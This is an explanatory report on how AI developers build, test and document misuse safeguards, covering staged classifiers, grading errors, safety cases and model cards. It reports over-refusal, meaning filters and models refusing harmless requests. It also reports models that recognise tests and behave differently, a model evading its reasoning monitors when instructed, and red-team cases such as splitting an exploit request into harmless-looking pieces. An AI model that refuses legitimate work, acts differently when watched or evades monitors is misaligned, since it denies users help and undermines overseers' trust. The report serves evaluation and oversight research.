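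Catching all 100 harmful requests would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. The false-flag rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half the flags to be correct.

Staged checks help because a flag at an early stage doesn't have to affect the user. The next table applies Cunningham and colleagues' rates, 5.5 percent passed on and 0.05 percent refused, to the same 10 million requests. The numbers of harmful requests caught and the last stage are invented. That stage is a review that keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and 1 percent of the false ones.

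| Stage | Requests flagged | Harmful ones among them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 550,000 | 98 | 0.02% |
| Probe and classifier together | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| Review of the account's history | 135 | 86 | 64% |

The probe can raise more than half a million false flags because each flag only triggers another check. The classifier then produces half as many false flags as the single filter, but about 98 of every 100 requests it blocks are still harmless. A developer could perhaps justify that error rate when a block sends the user to a weaker model. The developer couldn't justify closing 5,000 accounts on the same evidence, so enforcement needs another stage.

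The arithmetic holds only if each stage adds new information. A virologist's ordinary work may resemble a weapons project to the probe, the classifier and a reviewer reading her history, so repeated flags are weak evidence that she is building a weapon. Knowing who she is and where she works would help more.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Some developers collect that information in advance through trusted access, which gives vetted users looser filters. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1. At the September launch, life scientists could apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Security professionals had a programme too, but it did not yet include Mythos, so Anthropic pointed them to Claude Opus 5.

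A probe on Fable 5.1 screens all traffic and passes anything related to computer security to a trained classifier. The decision to block depends on both scores. Anthropic tries to block skills that help attackers more than defenders. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers often have to work from. It is also allowed to write secure code, fix known flaws and help a company respond to a break-in. Its biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's and restrict both dual-use research and direct work on weapons.

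As with Fable 5, most interfaces send flagged Fable 5.1 requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, and the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8. This is true for requests that the classifiers catch, but someone who gets past them reaches Fable 5.1 itself, which is a much stronger model.

The filters have been unpopular since Fable 5 launched in June. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned them conservatively and that they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as quite sensitive and frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to impose them. In August the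 company cut biology blocks by about 85 percent (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*) but kept virology and toxicology off limits.

Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to raise far fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than Opus 5. Because the new model is better at hacking, the company chose "a wider safety margin" while it improves the classifiers. It knowingly blocks some harmless and borderline work to miss fewer attacks. This is easier to justify when blocked users still get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of nothing. But security defenders stand to lose the most, because they need the stronger model for the subject the classifiers restrict.

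Outside testers found that the filters blocked requests with a stated goal more easily than requests that disguised it. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known exploits. The filters blocked requests that revealed this objective, but when the testers split the work into harmless-looking pieces, four of ten sessions ended with a working exploit. In all four, a weaker model supplied the decisive steps, and Anthropic expects such models to do about as well on their own. Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two. Anthropic found no jailbreak of "critical" severity, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks on a highly capable model.

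A jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls in June, and Anthropic withdrew the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned around the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. This result is weak evidence that the classifier would block other techniques.

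The November successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep the same arrangement, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but access and fallback have changed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces that both verification programmes have expanded and that security teams can now apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology questions now go to Opus 5 in most applications, while flagged security questions still go to Opus 4.8. On a test of hacking scenarios reported on the same page, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent, up from 61.7 for Mythos 5.1. A jailbreak that gets past Fable's security filter is therefore more useful to an attacker than it was in September.

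## Measuring whether a safety measure works

To claim that a safety measure works is to claim a difference: the model or product does less harm with the measure than without it. In the simplest form,

efficacy = (share of harmful answers without the measure) − (share with it)

To check a claim that a safety measure works, readers need the definition of harm, the results with and without the measure, the prompts, the grader that decided which answers were harmful, the number of attempts and the margin of error. Published claims often leave out several of these.

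### Setting up the comparison

The runs with and without the measure should differ in nothing else. Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 with and without the claude.ai system prompt meets that standard, but OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o doesn't. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists six things a safety test must specify before anyone can interpret it. They include what the attacker can do (send fixed prompts, adapt to the answers, alter the weights) and the exact model version, system prompt and settings. The list doesn't include a run without the measure, so a test could specify all six things and still not show whether the measure works.

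The test prompts determine what a rate of harmful answers measures. A fixed benchmark gives a repeatable rate, but only for its own prompts. Red-teamers change tactics as they go, so they find weaknesses that a fixed benchmark misses, but their success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

Most tests define harm as harmful text. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* for measuring uplift instead, meaning how much more harm a person could do with the model than with conventional tools. The UK AI Security Institute ran a study of this kind and reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded,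 about one in three of the model group would have. Testing a safeguard this way would require a third group using the protected model.

Small tests can also show large differences by chance. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 26 of 520 prompts (5 percent), and to 13 of 520 (2.5 percent) after the developer adds a filter. If the two runs used different prompts, the 95 percent margin of error on that drop is about 2.3 points, so the true drop could be close to zero. Using the same prompts in both runs makes it much easier to rule out chance. If the filter fixed 13 harmful answers and introduced none, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result only about once in 4,000 tries. Many researchers don't do these calculations. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, of which 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

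### Counting attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The same system could have an attack success rate of 1 percent if the tester allowed one attempt, or 63 percent if the tester allowed 100. Readers can compare two such rates only if they know how many attempts each test allowed.

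Real attempts are seldom independent. If a safeguard always fails on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest, the average failure rate is still 1 percent per attempt, but repeating the same prompt 100 times gains the attacker nothing. If half the prompts fail 2 percent of the time and the other half never fail, 100 attempts at each prompt succeed at least once on about 43 percent of prompts. The formula that assumes independence is useful as a warning that repeated attempts can raise the risk, but it predicts the actual success rate poorly, so testers do better to run the repeated attempts and report the results.

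The number of tests limits what a result with no failures can prove. A system that fails 1 percent of the time would pass 300 independent tests in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So after 300 tests with no failures, testers can say with the usual 95 percent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. The limit applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

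### How graders go wrong

Testing a safety measure requires deciding which answers count as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left the judgment to the grading model.

To see how much this matters, the researchers applied eight graders to the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models under attack. The lead author also labelled every answer by hand, following written guidelines. Four of the graders compare with those labels as follows (the last column follows from the error counts):

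| Grader | Harmful answers missed | Other answers wrongly flagged | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's service comes closest to the human rate in this table because it wrongly flagged about as many answers as it missed. Of the 58 answers it flagged, the human had labelled only 13 harmful. It missed fake news because it has no category for misinformation, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

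The choice of grader could reverse a comparison between models. Human labels showed little difference between an older and a newer model, at 4.2 and 5.0 percent. The HarmBench classifier put the older model's rate at 4.4 percent and the newer one's at 1.9, while OpenAI's service gave 3.5 and 7.7. The threshold for success also affected the result. When a model judge scored answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 percent if scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3 percent if only 5s did.

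Some of these disagreements are errors, but others reflect different ideas of success. A model that writes an absurd fake news story about a pizza-powered car has complied with a request for fake news, though nobody is likely to believe it. Wan and colleagues counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm, but they counted compliance with weapons and hacking requests even if the steps wouldn't work. A different rule would be just as defensible, provided the researchers stated it.

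Human graders also have limits. A grader who can program can tell whether malicious code would run, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Wan and colleagues had only one annotator, so their labels are a reference point rather than ground truth.

*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that model judges distinguish refusals from unsafe answers well but overrate replies such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after it. Ulurmak and Kurban describe further biases towards long answers, tidy formatting and text that resembles the judge's own. The formatting bias is a particular problem in safety tests because a refusal usually looks different from a full answer.

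Grading errors add up over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, and one flag counts as a successful attack, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63 percent of prompts after 100 attempts each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected reported success rates for such false alarms. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest was the weakest after correction. Checking a sample of the flagged answers by hand would reveal much of this error.

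### Testing for needless refusals

A grader that looks for harm can't measure over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* points out that a refusal of a harmless question is safe text, so Llama Guard correctly passes it and the over-refusal goes uncounted. Searching for stock phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared a phrase search with the agreed verdict of two model judges. The search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, compared with the judges' 20.9 percent, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It put Claude Opus 5's rate at 7.0 percent, compared with the judges' 11.5 percent, because that model words its refusals conversationally.

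The classic test of over-refusal is XSTest, from 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. XSTest is now close to useless for ranking leading models, since they answer nearly everything in it. Newer sets, such as OR-Bench-Hard (2024) and FalseReject (2025), still separate them. Jordan ran these and several harmful sets on six models in August 2026, with one answer per prompt. Refusal rates for four of the models:

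| Test | Opus 5: model refused | Opus 5: filter blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 6.2% | 17.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 15.7% | 13.0% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 45.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 59.7% | 34.6% | 71.2% | 91.6% | 98.4% |

Haiku 4.5 would look the safest of the four on HarmBench alone, but it also refused harmless prompts most often, so the two kinds of error should be reported together. Opus 5 looks lax on HarmBench until the filter's blocks are added to its refusals, which brings the total to 94.3 percent. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 itself refused less often than any other model Jordan tested, but with the filter the total is 23.6 percent, the third highest of the six. Anthropic describes Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest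 of any recent model, which fits the model's own refusals better than it fits the service customers use.

Since OpenAI trains its models for safe completions, GPT-5.6 Sol's 71.2 percent doesn't mean that it helped with the rest. Some prompts labelled harmless are probably borderline, and refusing those may be reasonable. Collecting only one answer per prompt also hides some inconsistency. When Jordan put refused harmless prompts to Opus 5 four more times, it gave a mix of answers and refusals on about one in ten of them. Under a looser rule for handling disagreements between the judges, that share rose to a fifth or more for every model.

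Filters that pass a request to another model also make it unclear which system the score describes. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included answers from the weaker fallback model and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On a different test, which used long agent tasks, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of them.

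Two benchmark collections from 2024 were meant to make safety scores comparable across companies. HELM Safety, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, averages the scores from five existing benchmarks, including XSTest and HarmBench. The average can hide over-refusal, because a model that refuses too much can do well on harmful prompts. AIR-Bench 2024 is broader, with 5,694 harmful prompts in 314 categories taken from government regulations and company policies, but it has no harmless prompts and so can't detect over-refusal. Jordan's tests cover two of HELM Safety's five benchmarks. Current models score close to the maximum on XSTest, while their own refusal rates on HarmBench range from 60 to 98 percent. Jordan didn't run AIR-Bench, and its original results don't show how models released since then would score.

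Some companies now report both kinds of error. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer needless refusals. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends fuller reporting, with false alarms on harmless prompts given alongside how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, and separate results for each version of a product that has different safeguards.

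### From test results to a decision

Good measurements don't settle how much protection is enough. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" is a rule for users. "Safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model" is a requirement that someone can test.
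2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and others keep the first two effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, such as red-teaming and tests on fixed prompt sets, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
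5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why. AISI also sees value in outside review and a public version, with redactions if necessary.

A template turns the principles into questions for the developer to answer. Neither the principles nor the template sets a minimum standard, so a developer could follow every step and still accept a weak safeguard, though the developer would have recorded its reasons.

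Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer might set such a mark. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Red-teamers try to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes them. A separate team estimates how much time account bans would add. The developer then calculates the expected yearly damage R:

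R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time t people are willing to spend, and p(t) is their chance of success after that time. The added risk, or uplift, is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the unprotected assistant's success curve, evidently a slip, since the uplift would then come out negative.)

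The red team's results enter through time:

p_protected( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unprotected( r/Q )

In this equation, r is the number of harmful requests answered, Q is the number a person would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. A person who gets the same answers with safeguards in place has the same chance of success as one without them, but takes longer to get them, and more people will have given up by then.

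Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people a year make an attempt. Each has a 1 percent chance of success, which rises to 11 percent for anyone who gets all 200 answers they need. Without safeguards, each person gets ten answers a day.

| Situation | Time to get 200 answers | People who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | 0.2 |
| Unprotected assistant | 20 days | 50% | 1.2 |
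| Protected assistant | 120 days | 5% | 0.3 |
| Protected, after a jailbreak spreads | 25 days | 45% | 1.1 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 1.0 to 0.1 successes per year, but most of that benefit disappears once someone publishes a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep testing after release and, if it finds that risk is on course to exceed the limit, correct the deployment or restrict access within a month. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. Allowing time to respond makes sense only for harms that take a long time to prepare, and they acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify where a few answers are enough to cause harm.

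They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. Experts estimate the number of attempts and the damage per success, and a tenfold error in either changes the answer tenfold. Still, a developer who uses the model has to explain why, say, seven hours of red-team effort should count as enough.

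### How strong safeguards are now

Timing how long experts need to get past a system's safeguards comes close to measuring whether the safeguards work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Experts needed ten minutes to find an attack that worked on most requests for help with biological misuse in the first system, and more than seven hours in the second. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

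AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and progress was uneven. Protection was often much weaker outside biology, and some systems answered some malicious requests without any attack. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In one set of results, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI also cautions that a compliant answer may not indicate risk, because it can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

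In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes hours of human effort a less dependable measure of what an attack requires. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. The estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak.

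Outside testers don't always get to test models before release. AISI had previously tested Anthropic's safeguards during development, and its findings led to changes, but it did not test Anthropic's 5.1 models before their September launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### Models that recognise tests

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues state this claim explicitly in their safety case. In 2025 they defended it partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing.

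There is now less reason to assume that models behave the same way in tests as in use. When AISI reviewed more than 2,700 records of its own tests for the December 2025 report, it found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, but in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests as tests in its written reasoning substantially more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

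A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. But if it behaves better when it suspects a test, refusal training will look more effective than it is. A separate filter is less exposed to this problem because it only scores text or internal activity, although a probe could still be affected if suspicion changes the activity it reads. Testers can reduce the problem by using requests from real conversations, as OpenAI did for part of its GPT-6 Astra evaluation. They can also give a model the same request with and without signs of a test and measure the difference. The problem would be harder to study in a model that reasons less openly, because Apollo's evidence came from the model's written reasoning.

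## How developers report their safety measures

For most chat models, readers who want to check a claim about a safety measure depend on the developer's own model card or system card.

### From a short form to a long document

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed model cards in a paper that went online in 2018 and appeared at a conference in 2019. Each card would be a short document describing what a model is for and how well it works, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and race. Hugging Face later added model cards to its site. Its template's sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, and Chae and colleagues note that developers often neglect them.

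A chat product contains more than a model, so a card that covers only the model omits some of the risk. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), Meta argued this under the name "system-level transparency". OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, published with the model in March 2023, compared answers from an early version with answers from the launched version.

Other companies followed with different kinds of documents. When Sidhpurwala and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, Meta had 22 system cards, mainly about the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft wrote "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products, and Google kept to model cards. No standard specified what these documents should contain.

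Google was also late in documenting Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available in spring 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the documentation was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported a week later that Google still had not published a card. Google later published a six-page card, which an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune found meager and worrisome. Google denied breaking any commitment and said it would publish a more detailed technical report with the final version.

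A six-page card would be unusually short today. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, and the system cards averaged 30,700 words. Elon Musk's company xAI was late to publish extensive cards, and Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first Grok model to have one. Free Systems' online index, *Model Cards*, lists 28 documents from nine developers, and 16 of the documents are from OpenAI or Anthropic.

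A card's length is a poor guide to how much it reveals about mitigations. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has about one page on data and training, and nearly 30 on whether people can still monitor the model by reading its reasoning. Monitoring is important, but a reader who wants to know how the model learned to refuse has only that one page and scattered remarks elsewhere.

### What a card tells about one safety measure

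A full account of a mitigation states the risk, the measure, how the measure was tested, the result and the remaining risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers all five for jailbreaks, though unevenly.

OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anyone who gets past its refusals therefore gains a lot. To counter this, OpenAI trains the model on attacks that other models generate and uses classifiers and other safeguards in the product.

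The developer tested the model for jailbreaks in two ways, both with the product's safeguards off. The first test used a fixed set of attack prompts about biology, violence and hacking. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, to check whether the model could also resist attacks it was not trained on. In the second test, attackers adjusted their approach over several turns. The model passed at a budget of n attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them, so the results show how risk grows with repeated attempts.

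Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests, but the fixed test exaggerates the difference. OpenAI had told the attackers to break its earlier models, and it acknowledges that those models were expected to score low. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 10,000 prompts, and 20 of those prompts defeat both. On a test made up of the older model's 100 failures, the older model scores 0 percent and the newer one 80 percent. OpenAI's benchmark of difficult real conversations has the same problem, because it also consists of cases that existing models handled badly. The multi-turn test mostly avoids this problem because its attackers adapt to each model, so its result is better evidence of progress.

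The card is more precise about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to take over a model working as an agent. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, which cut the failure rate to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level.

OpenAI is fairly frank about the remaining limitations but vaguer about its safety measures. It warns that its error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, and it reports that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers instruct it to try. In the card, OpenAI credits "new robustness safety training techniques" without explaining what is new about them. It also says, in the passage on jailbreaks, that the product's classifiers make harmful help much harder to obtain, but it gives no figure.

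### Four documents, four questions

The next table compares four documents on the same questions. The first two, both from September 2026, cover models that customers can access only through the developer or its partners. The other two cover open-weight models from Google and the Allen Institute for AI.

| Document | Refusal training described? | Filters around the model | Results with and without a measure | Could outsiders repeat the test? |
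|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card | Little detail | Probe and classifier for hacking; biology safeguards carried over from Fable 5 | System prompt cut harmful answers from 5.3% to 0.5% and raised needless refusals from 0 to 0.34% | No, because the public can't switch the classifiers off |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | In general terms | Classifiers, warning signs pooled across conversations, protections for teenagers, monitoring of agents | Self-harm and violence tests run with and without the pooled warning signs | Mostly not, because the prompts come from private conversations and in-house attackers |
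| Google, Gemma 4 report | "Train-time mitigations", with no number or source of examples | Up to whoever runs the model | Few policy violations with all filters off | In part, because anyone can run the model |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 report | Yes: 89,642 safety prompts from three named public sets for the smaller reasoning model | Up to whoever runs the model | Safety scores after each stage of training | Yes, with enough computing, because the data and code are public |

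Anthropic and OpenAI describe their tests at length but say very little about their training. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods of Fable 5 as undisclosed, although it calls the system card lengthy. The Olmo report, by contrast, is strongest on training. But releasing the weights doesn't guarantee a good account of the training, as the Gemma row shows.

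Both companies published newer cards in November. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training section of the Fable 5.2 card and earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on the models' capabilities, possible misuse and safeguards. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) outlines the safeguards part, which covers safety training, then resistance to jailbreaks, then real-time safeguards. This order helps readers see what each layer does. The card also includes risk ratings for both GPT-6.2 models, which are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

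Google spreads the same information over several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) aims to provide "essential information", including mitigation approaches and safety performance. For the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used a separate report to describe how someone might use the model to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind called its estimates of that harm highly uncertain because there is so little past experience to draw on. Someone who reads only the model card would miss the reasoning about which users the safeguards have to stop.

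The last column of the table is mostly negative for a partly defensible reason. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and labelled the results automatically. This is much closer to real use than invented prompts, but it depends on private conversations that outsiders can't access. The results needed checking even within OpenAI, where one bad score turned out to come from requests to translate offensive text, which the company allows.

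Outsiders can't necessarily reproduce a developer's results, even when the developer starts from a public test. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted StrongREJECT, a published jailbreak test. It dropped the examples that all its models had consistently handled safely and graded the rest with its own policy graders. The faster version of GPT-5.2 scored below its predecessor, and OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the graders. An outsider who ran the original test would therefore use different prompts and get different grades, and probably a higher score.

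### Answers in another document

OpenAI's update for GPT-5.2 describes its safety measures as largely those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This is part of a wider habit of reporting safety measures by referring to earlier documents. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the October release GPT-6.1 Terra, also supplements an earlier document, but it usefully includes its own sections on training, refusals and jailbreaks. Four of the eight recent items on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page are addenda or updates to earlier documentation. One of the four concerns GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the Astra card as an appendix less than three weeks after publishing the card.

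Some developers report on one model by referring to another. Anthropic states that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. For the known limitations of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Referring readers to an earlier description is reasonable when a safeguard hasn't changed, because 30 pages of repetition would bury what is new. It works badly when the reference is as vague as "largely the same", since a list of the differences would take only a paragraph.

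The older documents also change. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in the month it came out. It corrected health scores after finding a faulty set-up, rewrote part of the alignment section and removed a comparison chart. The card's change log records these revisions, which is more than many developers offer. OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures may come from later versions of old models, and that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with current ones because the policies, graders and data have changed. Readers can therefore follow a reference to an earlier card to learn what a safeguard was, but they can't use its scores to measure how much better the new one is.

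### One score for several layers

A developer can report how safe the finished product is without showing which layer made it safe. In OpenAI's tests for users under 18, for example, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI had added new teenage-safety training to the model and ran the tests with its protections for teenagers in place. The scores therefore reflect what a teenager would encounter, which is what parents care about, but they don't measure how much of that safety would remain if another company used the model without those protections.

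OpenAI runs its main safety tests without the product's safeguards, so the results describe the model alone and don't show what the filters add. A complete account would give results for the model alone, the filters alone and both together, including needless refusals in each case. Anthropic's research papers on its classifiers come close to this, but their figures are for experimental systems, and readers of a product's card shouldn't have to assume that those figures still apply.

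Mixing the layers together can mislead people about ability as well as safety. When Fable 5 returned in July after the export controls, users complained that it had become less intelligent. According to a software blogger's post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside testing company took a day to find the cause. The model was the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

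Anthropic listed Fable and Mythos side by side in its launch table for the 5.1 models. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of working at a computer's command line, and Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote. Because both products use the same weights, the comparison isolates the filters' effect on performance unusually well. paddo points out that the lost tasks had nothing to do with hacking, so the whole gap comes from false alarms. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the same filters stopped.

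Developers publish some of the most useful figures only outside the card. Anthropic reported an 85 percent cut in biology blocks in a product announcement, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), two months after the card. That figure is relative, so it could describe a fall from 4 percent of conversations to 0.6 percent or from 0.4 percent to 0.06 percent, which would affect very different numbers of people.

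### A filter reported in detail

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse and published a model card for it. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, but this method can't detect new ones. A classifier estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a few such classifiers exist and that their makers had published almost nothing about how well they work. The five writers give good reasons for favoring model cards, though one of them, Margaret Mitchell, led the original model card proposal.

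The card covers the classifier's design, its intended use, the categories it applies and the basic facts about its data, which came through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. It goes into detail on two quantities that any filter has to trade against each other:

- recall = abuse images flagged / all abuse images
- precision = abuse images flagged / all images flagged

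A platform needs both figures to choose its threshold.

OpenAI also broke the results down by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal detected about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5 and 90.3 percent for the other groups. Images tagged as showing Black children were therefore about two and a half to four times as likely to be missed. An overall figure would have hidden this gap. For example, if one image in ten had that tag and the signal detected 87 percent of the rest, total recall would still be about 84 percent.

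Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap matters for children to the extent that the test images resemble real ones. They also expect OpenAI to look for the cause and show improvement. Other developers' classifiers may be better or worse for Black children, but nobody outside those organisations can tell.

Even with this card, outsiders can't repeat the test, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. The developer can still report what it measured, on whom and at which threshold. The equivalent figures for a filter on chemistry questions would be no harder to publish.

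### Cards for open-weight models

Detailed documents from large companies are a small part of what developers publish about safety. Chae and colleagues searched the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, as of January 11, 2026, for safety words. They sorted the words into the risk categories of a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and counted a card towards a category if it contained at least one of that category's words.

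| What the card or listing contained | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

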